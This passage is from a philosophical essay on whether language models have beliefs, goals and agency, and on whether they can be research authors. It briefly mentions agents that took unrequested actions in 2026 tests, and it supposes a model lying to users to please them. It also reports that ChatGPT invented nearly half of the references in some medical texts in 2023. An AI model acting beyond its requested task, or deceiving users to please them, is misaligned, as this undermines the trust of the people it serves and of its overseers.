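To test whether the intentional stance works on LLMs, Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. According to its answers, Balzac married Ewelina Hańska in Berdychiv, Ukraine, in 1850. When Frankish then asked whether Balzac had been in Rome on his wedding day, the answer was no. Someone who knew only that the program was designed to simulate conversation could predict that the reply would be suitable. To predict that it would be "no", it helps to suppose that the system believes the wedding took place in Berdychiv. Frankish adopts the shallow approach partly to give LLMs the benefit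 of the doubt, but he still concludes that they have few kinds of mental state and that everything they do on purpose is an action of a single type.

On deep theories, whether a system has beliefs also depends on what is inside it. According to representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, a belief is an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way and helps produce behaviour in the way beliefs do. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, later nicknamed Blockhead, that stores every possible conversation in a giant database and looks up each reply. It would converse as well as a person, so an interpretationist may have to credit it with beliefs, but a representationalist can object that it contains only stored replies.

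Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that LLMs are not literally Blockheads. The models memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity for this is limited, and they also produce text that does not appear in their training data. A representationalist therefore has to examine what happens inside them.

### What researchers have found inside the models

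Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation, and argue that LLMs meet all of them. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5" and "D6", without the rules or a picture of the board. The model still learned to produce legal moves. To find out how, the researchers trained separate programs, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activity alone whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong just 1.7 percent of the time, so the activity carries information about the board, as the first condition requires.

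This isn't enough by itself, because a powerful probe might compute the position from a record of the moves in the activity, even if the model didn't use the position. Fodor's condition is that a representation must have effects. Li and colleagues therefore edited the internal activity to match a different position, and the model's moves changed accordingly. Othello-GPT could also produce suitable moves for positions that can never arise in a legal game. It did equally well when the researchers excluded from its training every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which is hard to explain by memorisation.

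Freire and colleagues object that finding information in a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. That is a fair criticism of studies that rely on probes alone, but Li and colleagues tested use directly by editing the model's activity.

The evidence is more mixed for the third condition, that the internal states should work together in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Some researchers think that Othello-GPT picks its moves with thousands of narrow rules, which looks less like reasoning than a few general principles would. Vafa and colleagues (2024), who also studied navigation and logic puzzles, found that models can pass the existing tests even when their internal picture of the problem is not very coherent. By contrast, Nanda and colleagues (2023) watched a small network learn addition in which the numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. At first it memorised the examples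 and failed on new ones. Later in training it developed a general method, equivalent to adding positions on a circle, and then lost the parts that stored the memorised answers.

The fourth condition is that a representation must share the structure of what it represents, as a map does. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, with sample answers giving the position of the 1. When the samples covered only north and east, the model could still label positions to the south and west. It must have learned from text how the four directions relate, so once it had matched some of them to the grid, it could work out the rest.

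The fifth condition concerns a representation's origins. Some philosophers hold that a state in a toad's brain represents small, dark, moving things because toads with such states caught more flies and left more offspring. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects in a similar way, since it keeps the settings that reduce error. They don't think it matters that training, unlike evolution, doesn't rely on random mutations.

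Most of these experiments used small or old models, but in 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, turned particular inputs into outputs. When it wrote rhyming verse, activity connected with the rhyme word appeared before the model began the line that would end with it. In one case the first line ended in "grab it", and the model prepared "rabbit" as the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". This is good evidence that a model can prepare for later words even though it outputs one word at a time.

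Another Anthropic experiment from 2025 tested whether models can report on their own internal states. Jack Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a certain concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio 2026), a sceptical paper, rightly stresses that this ability is highly unreliable. But the concept was nowhere in the text of the conversation, so even occasional success suggests that an internal state with a definite content can influence what a model outputs about itself. The experiment therefore helps representationalists more than interpretationists, who would want to see much more consistent behaviour, but it doesn't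 show that the model felt anything.

All this makes a strong case that LLMs represent parts of the world. The case that they believe anything is weaker, because people can represent things they don't believe, as when they imagine that the moon is made of cheese. To believe something, one must somehow treat it as true. Some researchers have reported that LLMs internally distinguish true sentences from false ones, but Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue in other work that those studies are flawed.

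### Do the models have stable goals?

Goldstein and Levinstein think that having beliefs and desires also requires robust dispositions to act, and they leave open whether LLMs have them. They reject the argument that a text program can't act because it has no body. A person who could only send messages could still want things and make plans. Models also adapt their play in simple economic games such as the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3 made higher offers if it had already played the responder.

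Coding agents provide better evidence. They divide a large job into smaller ones, write the code, run tests and change the plan when something fails. It is natural to say that an agent wants to meet the user's specification and believes that the error is in a certain file, and this way of talking predicts a good deal of what it does next. But Goldstein and Levinstein raise three doubts:

- The user sets the goal, so the agent's apparent desire may only reflect the instructions.
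- An agent that starts each session from nothing doesn't build up beliefs over time.
- Its behaviour results from several layers of training and instructions, which may not add up to one coherent set of goals.

The first doubt seems to me a weak objection to desire in general, since employees also get their goals from someone else and really do pursue them. The second applies to fewer systems than it used to, now that many agents keep notes between sessions. The third is more serious. It is connected with what Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the greatest threat to the idea that LLMs have beliefs and desires, which is that small changes in the wording of a prompt can lead to very different behaviour. If a model recommends a treatment when the question is worded one way and advises against it when the question is worded another way, it is hard to say what the model believes about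 the treatment.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways interpretationists could respond to inconsistencies in a model's outputs. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another is writing. Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the outputs, and some of them are lies. The second response is risky because interpretationists attribute beliefs in order to predict behaviour, and if they can explain away any inconsistency as a lie, the supposed beliefs no longer predict anything. The first avoids this problem, but only if behaviour within a single conversation is consistent enough. Goldstein and Levinstein propose testing this by varying the prompts in games and checking whether the model's strategy stays the same.

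Representationalists may get an answer sooner, because researchers can inspect and alter every number inside a model, which they can't do with a brain. Researchers still have to find out whether the same internal state guides behaviour across different prompts.

### From ordinary descriptions to a whole mind

Goldstein and Levinstein start from theories of mind and check whether LLMs satisfy them. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think this is the wrong place to begin. We don't need a theory of mind or a brain scan to know that our neighbours have beliefs, so they see no reason to demand either for ChatGPT. Their argument has two premises:

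1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. It also makes suggestions, corrects its mistakes and gives reasons for what it says.
2. Mental features are connected, so that having some of them is good evidence of having others.

The second premise relies on familiar connections. Anyone who reliably answers questions about France knows things about France, and anyone who knows something believes it. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. Something that can choose actions to reach its goals can reason. Cappelen and Dever claim only that it is reasonable to move from one to the next, just as we normally infer an intention when we see an action, not that these links hold by definition. They conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with beliefs, desires and plans.

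Most sceptics will reject the first premise. One way is to call "ChatGPT answered my question" loose talk, like "my refrigerator is angry at me today". Cappelen and Dever reply that people take back loose talk when challenged. Asked whether a refrigerator can really be angry, its owner will admit that the ice machine is broken. But someone who says that ChatGPT told them how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it and describe the directions. Loose talk can also take words like "roughly", as in "dinner will be ready in roughly an hour", but "Claude roughly answered my question" just means that the answer was slightly off the point. And we can say "Simon answered our question, and so did Claude" without seeming to change the meaning of "answered".

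Another way to reject the premise is to say that users are pretending, like children who treat leaves as teacups. The comparison has some merit because such games can surprise the players. If the wind blows a leaf away, a guest at the tea party has lost a cup, and a user could likewise pretend that Claude had told them something they didn't expect. Cappelen and Dever answer that people who are pretending generally know it, and chatbot users don't think they are pretending.

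These replies show fairly well that people mean what they say about chatbots, but not that they are right. A driver who says the satnav told her to turn left will also stand by it, and she may add that her passenger told her the same thing. Few of us conclude that the satnav has beliefs. It seems more likely that "told" has an undemanding sense in which a machine can tell us things without believing them, and in that sense the second premise doesn't get us from telling to belief. Cappelen and Dever can answer that LLMs do far more than satnavs, such as explaining themselves and accepting corrections. But then the argument depends on the range and coherence of the behaviour, which an interpretationist would look at anyway, and the ordinary use of words adds little.

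ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, gave some users the impression that it understood them. Cappelen and Dever argue that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but lasts with LLMs. Freire and colleagues reply that LLMs' accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that better performance might only make the illusion last longer. The decline in accuracy is not decisive, because Cappelen and Dever are right that something can perform poorly and still have a mind. Small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody doubts that they have thoughts. The possibility of a longer-lasting illusion is harder to rule out by observation alone.

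### Can sceptics explain the appearances away?

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two common ways of arguing that LLMs only appear to have minds. In the paper, "deflationism" is the view that LLMs have no mental states, and "inflationism" is the view that they have at least some.

The first strategy is to look for failures. If a student does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, we suspect that the student has memorised the answers. Sceptics similarly point to tasks that LLMs fail after a small change. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured son, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died, or so that the text stressed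 that the surgeon was a man.

Grzankowski and colleagues reply that people make comparable mistakes. Many readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's, and we don't conclude that they can't reason. LLMs became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. This limitation is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Arguing from failures can still show that models lack a particular ability, if the failures are widespread and have no such explanation. It is less promising as an argument against reasoning in general, especially since the mathematical results of 2026.

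The second strategy relies on where the behaviour comes from. Sceptics say that an LLM only multiplies matrices, or only predicts the next word, so there is no need to mention beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this works only if the sceptic's explanation competes with one that mentions beliefs, and is better. Often the two don't compete. Nerve signals and thirst may both correctly explain why someone reaches for a glass. A system might well have to reason to predict the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because training rewarded a model for predicting words, the model does nothing else. They add that later stages of training reward other things.

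Where the explanations do compete, Grzankowski and colleagues find the sceptic's uninformative. "It predicts the next word" fits every possible output equally well, so we can't use it to predict which problems a model will solve. If we suppose instead that a model can keep track of what different people believe, we can predict that it will do well on new stories in which one character is mistaken. But if the model does badly on them, we should give up the supposition, so inflationists who rely on prediction can't dismiss all the failures found using the first strategy.

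Grzankowski and colleagues think the origin of LLMs' behaviour may explain it completely in one area, their descriptions of feelings. LLMs learn from a huge number of texts in which people describe their feelings, so we need not suppose that LLMs feel anything to explain why they can produce such descriptions. This is one reason to treat consciousness separately from belief. Cappelen and Dever deliberately leave consciousness out of their book, and Goldstein and Levinstein ask only about beliefs, desires and intentions.

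Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism. On this view, people's readiness to attribute mental states to LLMs is some evidence that LLMs have them, though further findings could overturn it. The evidence is stronger for states that require little, such as belief on Fodor's account, than for consciousness. Human belief may involve self-awareness and emotion that Fodor's account leaves out, but they think a state that met only Fodor's conditions would still be mental. Someone could object that this makes the claim trivial, because almost anything has beliefs if the definition requires little enough. They answer that the definition isn't arbitrary, since it picks out a real kind of state that people and machines might share. I find this plausible, but then "LLMs have beliefs" will sound much more exciting than it is unless we say which kind of belief we mean.

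None of these experiments would change Fenoglio's view. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom, he argues that asserting something means taking on a commitment that others can challenge and hold the speaker accountable for. In a conversation with an LLM, he thinks, only the human takes on such commitments. Greater ability wouldn't change that, because he regards being a participant in mutual criticism as a social position, which no test of an isolated system could detect. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines that position. This may be a good account of what it takes to make a promise or answer for a claim, but it doesn't settle whether LLMs have beliefs, since a two-year-old can believe that there are biscuits in the tin long before anyone holds the child accountable for what it says.

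## Do language models act on their own account?

Some philosophers think that bacteria act, although bacteria believe nothing. So even if LLMs have no beliefs, they might still do things on their own account. Philosophers disagree sharply about whether they do. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Luciano Floridi (2023) holds that we have built things that act without understanding anything. Barandiaran and Almendros take the opposite view, describing LLMs as "(collective) intelligence without agency", by which they mean the intelligence of the people who wrote the training texts.

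### Agency without intelligence

Floridi asked the early 2023 version of ChatGPT for a short summary of *The Divine Comedy*. The summary was too long, but he thought it was better than a mediocre student's. He also asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, and the program failed to work out that it was Laura. He concludes that LLMs process the form of texts without understanding any of their content, yet often succeed anyway.

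In Floridi's view, an agent must be able to make a difference to the world and learn to make a different or better one. A sea wave can do only the first, whereas reinforcement learning had improved ChatGPT's answers. Before AI, Floridi says, people had met this kind of agency only in animals, or believed they had met it in gods and spirits. Current models get Laura's name right, but this hardly affects his claim about agency. If LLMs turn out to understand what they write, he will have to give up "without intelligence" but can keep "agency". According to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's notice for one of his lectures, he suggests that we stop debating whether AI "really" thinks and ask what kind of agency it has.

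Behind this is a broader view on which everything that exists is information. As Barandiaran and Almendros summarise it, an agent is something that can act on its informational surroundings and be affected by them, which puts programs and animals on the same footing. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, had already proposed three guidelines for calling something an agent:

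- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Floridi and Sanders add that the answer depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features one chooses to observe. An engineer and a traveller may observe the agent that booked the trip to Vienna at different levels. The engineer, looking at a single run of the model, sees fixed numbers turn an input into a list of scores. Since the numbers are fixed and nothing happens until new text arrives, the model lacks adaptability and autonomy at this level. The traveller sees a system that keeps searching long after the request and handles the next trip differently because it saved a note about this one. At that level, it meets all three guidelines. On Floridi and Sanders's view, neither observer is mistaken.

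In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Maud van Lier objects that this makes the word "agent" nearly useless. Floridi and Sanders themselves write that, on their basic definition, "there is no difference between Jan and an earthquake" (Jan is a human being). The objection works against the basic definition, which covers anything that changes its surroundings, but less well against the three guidelines, because an earthquake doesn't revise the rules that govern its behaviour.

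Van Lier also points out that ChatGPT produced meaningful text only together with a person who wrote the prompt and checked the result. If there was an agent, it was the pair, which did have intelligence. This was a fair description of a chatbot in 2023, but it fits an agent that works unattended for forty minutes much less well.

Wong (2025), like Barandiaran and Almendros, makes the more basic complaint that Floridi and many others simply assume that artificial systems can act. The three guidelines partly separate actions from mere events, since a person pushed along by the wind is only responding to an outside stimulus. But a hiccup needs no outside stimulus, and we don't hiccup on our own account either.

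### What makes a bacterium an agent

Barandiaran and Almendros take their stricter conditions from *Defining Agency*, a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde that reviews definitions of agency from AI, robotics and biology. The paper finds that these definitions all describe an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. It derives three conditions from this description.

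The first condition is individuality, which means that the system must itself create the distinction between it and its surroundings. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. The second is normativity, which means that the system regulates what it does by its own norms, so that things can go well or badly for it. The third is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system is the source of its activity and doesn't merely undergo what happens to it. It can be the source without supplying the energy. The wind supplies most of the energy for a gliding bird, but the bird steers with small movements of its wings, and it seems right to call that an action.

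The standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. It alternates between swimming straight and tumbling into a new direction, and it tumbles less often as the sugar concentration around it rises. Its metabolism builds the molecules it is made of, including the membrane that separates it from the water, so it makes itself an individual. Because it must keep rebuilding itself, some things are good for it and others are bad, whatever an observer may think. Sugar keeps the process going, and a poison that damages the membrane can end it. The bacterium improves its own situation by swimming towards the sugar and absorbing it. The three conditions are connected, because the bacterium's actions help keep it in existence.

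Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, asks how this differs from a candle flame or a hurricane, which also keep going by exchanging matter and energy with their surroundings. She draws on enactivism, the view that minds arise from a creature's active interaction with its environment. Enactivists such as Ezequiel Di Paolo hold that an agent must be able to improve its situation when conditions worsen. A flame running out of wax just shrinks, while a bacterium running out of sugar changes how it swims.

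People also maintain themselves in ways that go beyond metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a web of habits and projects that lasts only because the person keeps acting on it. One of them thinks of himself as a philosopher, and struggling to get his sentences right is part of what keeps him one. But not everything that serves a person's goals is that person's action. When a nurse cares for a hospital patient, the care serves the patient's needs, but the nurse is the one acting.

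### How a language model compares

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that LLMs fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. An LLM doesn't produce or repair itself, and it is hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the trained weights, the text passing through them or the chips, which work the same way whatever they are calculating. Dependence on others can't be the whole problem, because newborn babies also depend on others to survive. But a baby's body uses milk to grow and repair itself, while an LLM's outputs don't change the LLM.

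On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that engineers chose the measure of error used in training, and that the model's continued existence doesn't depend on getting anything right. They also point out that models could often find mistakes in their own output when asked to, but never did so unprompted. They call LLMs "purpose-structured", because their output has the form of texts that people wrote for some purpose, and "purpose-bounded", because later training keeps the output within limits that people find acceptable. They deny that this makes LLMs purposeful.

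Asymmetry is less clear-cut. A prompt starts the model, and the calculation then runs mechanically to the next token. But each new token becomes part of the input, so the model partly shapes the conditions for its own later calculations. Memory and software tools let it shape them more.

### An automaton that converses

Barandiaran and Almendros call an LLM an "interlocutor automaton" rather than an ordinary tool. An automaton can carry out long sequences of steps without human help, but it doesn't set its own norms. An LLM takes commands in everyday language, can give commands to itself and to other programs, and can partly check whether the result fits the command.

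They use "interlocutor" to mean both a partner in conversation and a go-between, here between people and the mass of digitised writing. An LLM is therefore "a library-that-talks", which improves on Gopnik's comparison by accounting for the conversation. They think the experience of conversing with it can be genuine even though nobody is there. The user supplies the missing partner, much as people do when they rehearse an argument with an absent friend. An LLM can also help form the user's intentions, which they call midtended agency, but the user is still the agent.

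They also distinguish operations, actions and tasks. An operation is a sequence of events that someone can interpret as leading to an end state. An action has its goal set by the agent who performs it. A task is anything that would be an operation if a machine did it and an action if a person did. Adding up a restaurant bill, for example, is a task because it is an action when the waiter does it and an operation when the till does. Words such as "writer", "painter" and "interlocutor" apply to whoever or whatever performs a task, so we can say that an LLM wrote a letter without implying that it acted.

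This gives sceptics a reply to Cappelen and Dever, who argued that ChatGPT answers questions, that answering is an action, and that actions involve intentions. If answering is a task, the second premise fails for machines. Cappelen and Dever could object that this vocabulary assumes that machines don't act. They would have a point, since the three terms only state a conclusion that the three conditions have to support.

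### A test that doesn't require life

A philosopher and a physicist, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, wanted a threshold for agency that a machine could in principle reach, so they require neither life nor consciousness. They start from the idea that some things are up to an agent. It is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent at a given moment always depends on three factors:

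- its accessible history, which is what this individual has learned and achieved
- its adaptive repertoire, the ways in which it can interact with its surroundings, which it can extend
- its external environment.

The agent's actions change all three in turn. An agent also develops new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns from other monkeys to crack food open with a stone may then try to crack open whatever it finds. We can therefore predict roughly what an agent will do from the kind of agent it is, but not exactly, because each agent has its own past. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil call this "indeterminate determinability", a term from the philosopher Edmund Husserl.

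The bacterium, the enactivists' favourite example of an agent, is not an agent by this test. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that single-celled organisms regulate themselves, but that how one reacts to light, for example, seems to depend entirely on its kind and not on what it has learned as an individual.

The LLMs of 2024 didn't pass either, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought the necessary parts already existed in two separate systems. The first was Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, in which ChatGPT controlled the inhabitants. Each character started with a paragraph about its identity, then stored what it did, drew general conclusions from these memories a few times per simulated day, and made plans. When the researchers prompted one character to organise a Valentine's party, it invited nine others, three of whom invited more, and those who accepted changed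 their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think one could call the characters genuine agents within the simulation, though Park and colleagues make no such claim. But the characters' history and plans mattered only in an artificial town where the possible effects of every action were fixed in advance.

The second system, Coscientist, worked in the real world. It connected GPT-4 to four modules: a web search, a reader for technical documents, a program for running code, and chemistry laboratory equipment. When told to perform a particular reaction, it looked up the method, calculated the quantities, read the manual for a device that heats and shakes samples, and carried out the experiment. But it could use only those modules, and it kept nothing from one experiment to the next. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged it more like a tool than an agent. They proposed giving such a system a lasting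 memory, like the Smallville characters', and letting it find new uses for its modules or write new ones.

### What the agents of 2026 change

Many of these additions are now ordinary features. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, describes agents that revise their plans, check their progress against their goals and continue until the task seems complete. Coding agents fix their own errors without being asked to look for them, and many agents keep notes.

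These corrections refute one piece of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence, the claim that LLMs never notice their mistakes unless prompted. They don't show that the normativity condition is met, because that depends on whose standard the mistake violates. When the booking agent rejected a hotel because the trip would have cost 560 euros, it was applying the traveller's limit of 500. Enactivists care about what happens to a system when it falls short of a standard, not whether it chose the standard. A bacterium got its standards from evolution, but it dies if it keeps swimming towards poison. If the booking agent reserves a room for the wrong week, the traveller has the problem, and the program runs the next day as before. The company may withdraw an agent that makes too many mistakes, but then the company is applying its own standards.

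An agent's notes give it a history and make it different from other agents that run on the same model, but they don't make it something that keeps itself in existence. Enactivists accept that a web of habits can constitute an individual, and an agent that writes notes, acts on them and revises them has something a little like that. But habits fade if nobody practises them, whereas a file of notes stays the same while the agent does nothing. Anyone with access can also copy the file and start a second agent with an equal claim to the same past.

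The new features make the most difference to asymmetry. During a long task, an agent responds mainly to the results of its own earlier steps, such as the pages it searched for and the error messages its code produced. The user's original request may be a tiny part of the text the model is processing. The agent therefore contributes much more to its own behaviour than a ball rolling downhill does.

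Ferreira points out, however, that something outside the agent, such as a request, schedule or command, typically still has to start it. He imagines a personal assistant that notices three things at once: an urgent alert from the user's workplace, several messages from relatives about something at the children's school, and a sign that the user has been sitting still for hours. The work alert should come first, unless the messages are about a child on the way to hospital. Ferreira calls deciding whether, when and how to respond the "activation problem", and he thinks current agents mostly deal with a later problem, how to carry out a task once they have it. Even the agents that took unrequested actions in tests in 2026 were working on tasks people had given them.

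An outside trigger doesn't by itself disqualify a system from being an agent, since sugar also triggers the bacterium's response. But the bacterium keeps itself alive whether or not sugar is nearby, while the booking agent does nothing between requests. On the enactivist account, the agents of 2026 come much closer than a chatbot to satisfying the asymmetry condition, but they still fail the other two.

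Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's test gives a different result. An agent that keeps notes has an accessible history, one that can write and reuse its own programs has an adaptive repertoire, and the internet is a real environment. New goals are harder to establish. Suppose that the booking agent finds hidden fees on a website, saves a note about them, and from then on checks every site for hidden fees before comparing prices. Nobody gave it that aim, which developed from its own experience, much as the monkey's did. An agent like this seems to pass the test. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil wrote that systems meeting their conditions might exist by the time their paper appeared.

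However, passing the test may not prove much. If the deployer turns off the notes, the same system stops being an agent, which seems a large change to result from a setting. The test also specifies what influences the things that are up to an agent, but not what makes anything up to it in the first place. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deliberately leave that to other kinds of theory. A sceptic can therefore accept that the booking agent has all these features and still deny that the choice of hotel was up to it.

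### Is the answer built into the definition?

The main objection to the enactivist account is that its definition of agency comes from studying bacteria, so the finding that computers don't meet it may show only that computers differ from bacteria.

Barandiaran and colleagues reply that their definition isn't restricted to living organisms. It describes how a simple cell is organised and leaves out the chemistry, so anything organised in the same way would count. Tomczyk adds that the three conditions never mention life. In her view, some groups can meet them, and so can a person combined with a device, although neither is an organism. She admits that they can do so only because they have living parts, but she expects that an autonomous artificial system, if anyone ever built one, could also meet the conditions and would function just like an organism without being biologically alive. Barandiaran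 and Almendros also leave open the possibility of a truly digital agent. One can imagine a program that has to earn the money for its own computing time, and so at least has something to lose, and that rewrites itself when its income falls.

Barandiaran and colleagues also give an argument for individuality that doesn't depend on biology. If a system counts as an individual only because an observer treats it as one, we have to explain what makes the observer an individual. If the answer is another observer, the explanation never ends. So at least some things must make themselves individuals.

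This doesn't show that every agent must do so. People may be self-made individuals who decide to treat the model, the harness and the notes as one booking agent, and then the explanation ends with the people. Enactivists can answer that such an agent would get its identity from us. That is probably true, but asking whether a derived identity is enough for agency is much like asking whether derived intentionality is enough for thought, and opponents such as Dennett would say that it may be.

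The enactivist definition is therefore not biased against machines, since it specifies what a machine would need to qualify as an agent. But what counts as an agent depends heavily on the examples a definition starts from. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil started from humans and higher animals instead of cells, and their account excludes bacteria but may include some software.

### One booking agent, several verdicts

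In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung replaces a single threshold for agency with a profile of five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the surrounding world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A system can score high on one and low on another. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think we also need a threshold, because we treat agents differently from things that merely resemble them. They say we rely on machines but don't trust them to have our well-being at heart.

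The table applies each account to a bacterium and to a version of the booking agent that keeps notes from trip to trip, checks its own work and can write small programs.

| Account | Requirement | Bacterium | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability | Probably yes | Yes for the whole system, no for a single run of the model |
| Enactivist | Individuality | Yes | No |
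| Enactivist | Normativity | Yes | No |
| Enactivist | Interactional asymmetry | Yes | Largely, once someone has given it a task |
| Threshold model | History, repertoire, environment and new goals | No | Probably, as long as it keeps its notes |
| Five-part profile | No pass mark | Goal-directed, but doesn't plan ahead | Good at planning, less autonomous, and disputed on acting for reasons |

We can't tell from any of these verdicts whom to blame when something goes wrong. If a cook leaves chicken out in the sun and the guests fall ill, the bacteria meet all three enactivist conditions, but everyone blames the cook. Floridi and Sanders likewise allow that something can be an agent, even a moral one, without being responsible for what it does. So an agent must have something more than these accounts require if its action is to shift blame away from the person who set events in motion. Van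 Lier suggests this might be the ability to work out why an action upsets others. We don't expect that of a cat, so we don't hold it responsible for scratching the couch, but we do hold a twelve-year-old responsible for writing on the wall.

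## Who deserves credit for research done with a language model?

Several research articles listed ChatGPT as an author soon after its release in November 2022. Editors of scientific journals had to decide whether that was acceptable, although philosophers had not agreed on whether LLMs act. Many journals have since banned the practice, for a reason that has little to do with whether LLMs have beliefs or consciousness.

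### What journals expect of an author

In research, an author need not be the person who wrote the text. The most widely accepted criteria come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, authorship gives people credit, which affects their careers and income, and it also makes them answerable for the work. An author must meet all four of these conditions:

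- a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data
- drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content
- final approval of the published version
- agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Someone who only raised the money, supervised the research group in a general way or helped with the writing gets an acknowledgement instead.

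The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. In January 2026 it added a section on AI to its recommendations. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* tells researchers not to list AI as an author or cite it as one, and makes humans responsible for checking its output.

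The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors, took the same position earlier. COPE (2023) adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. (Copyright law has its own test for authorship.) The people who sign a paper are fully responsible even for the parts that a tool produced.

The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal in its field, also accepts only human authors. Its *Submission Guidelines* require them to take full responsibility for the paper's correctness and citations. If an LLM contributed an idea or a proof, they must describe the contribution and say where in the paper it appears. An LLM could therefore supply a paper's central idea without being listed as an author, though the human authors would have to declare its contribution.

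Accountability is a less exact standard than it sounds. A 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccination in the journal *Anaesthesia* had more than 15,000 coauthors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that the committee's fourth condition is too strong for medical research in general, because teams divide the work so widely. Journals also list authors who died before publication and can't answer questions about the paper.

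These exceptions do little to support counting an LLM as an author. In a large team, a person is responsible for each part of the work, and the committee expects authors to know who that is. If a statistician gets a figure wrong, the others know whom to ask, and the statistician's reputation may suffer. An LLM can also explain the figure, and may even find the mistake, but a retraction has no consequences for it. The authors who died were accountable while they did the work.

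### The senior author who writes nothing

If the LLM can't be an author, perhaps the person who directs it can. Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) defend this view in *Authorship Without Writing* by comparing two imaginary professors. Professor Smith gives her postdoc, Charlie, the basic idea for a paper, a rough structure and some citations. Charlie writes a draft, Smith criticises it, and Charlie makes the changes she asks for. Smith then checks the argument and the citations and adds her name as senior author, without having written a word of the manuscript. Professor Jones does the same with an LLM instead of a postdoc, declares that she used it, and signs as the only author.

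The argument is short:

1. Smith counts as an author of her paper.
2. If she does, Jones counts as an author of hers.
3. So Jones counts as an author too.

The first premise follows from the medical editors' criteria because Smith contributed to the conception, reviewed the draft critically, approved the final version and answers for it. The second holds because Jones made the same contributions. The conclusion is not that researchers should work like Jones, and it leaves open whether her LLM is also an author.

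Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to revise the criteria. Hurshman and colleagues point out that if authors had to write some of the text themselves, Smith would lose her authorship along with Jones, and so would many people who now make substantial contributions to joint papers, including thousands of those who collected and interpreted data for the *Anaesthesia* paper. Hurshman and colleagues don't rule out a revision. They also limit their claim to research, since finding the words is a large part of the work in a poem or a novel.

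One could object that writing is communication, which requires an intention to be understood. If an LLM has no intentions, nobody intended the sentences in Jones's draft, and the paper has no author. Hurshman and colleagues suggest that Jones supplies the intention when she reviews the text and accepts it as what she wants to say. Bibliotechnists had trouble finding a human intention behind a name like "Tolliver", which the user hadn't seen before the model produced it. A human intention is easier to find in Jones's case because she reads every sentence before she endorses it.

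Jones also has more to check than Smith does. In a 2023 study of medical texts written by ChatGPT, only 7 percent of the references were correct. Another 46 percent were real but wrongly cited, and 47 percent didn't exist. Models have improved a great deal since, but Jones still has no colleague to share the responsibility with. Hurshman and colleagues conclude that if she does her job properly, her contribution may be more authorial than Smith's.

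### How far the analogy goes

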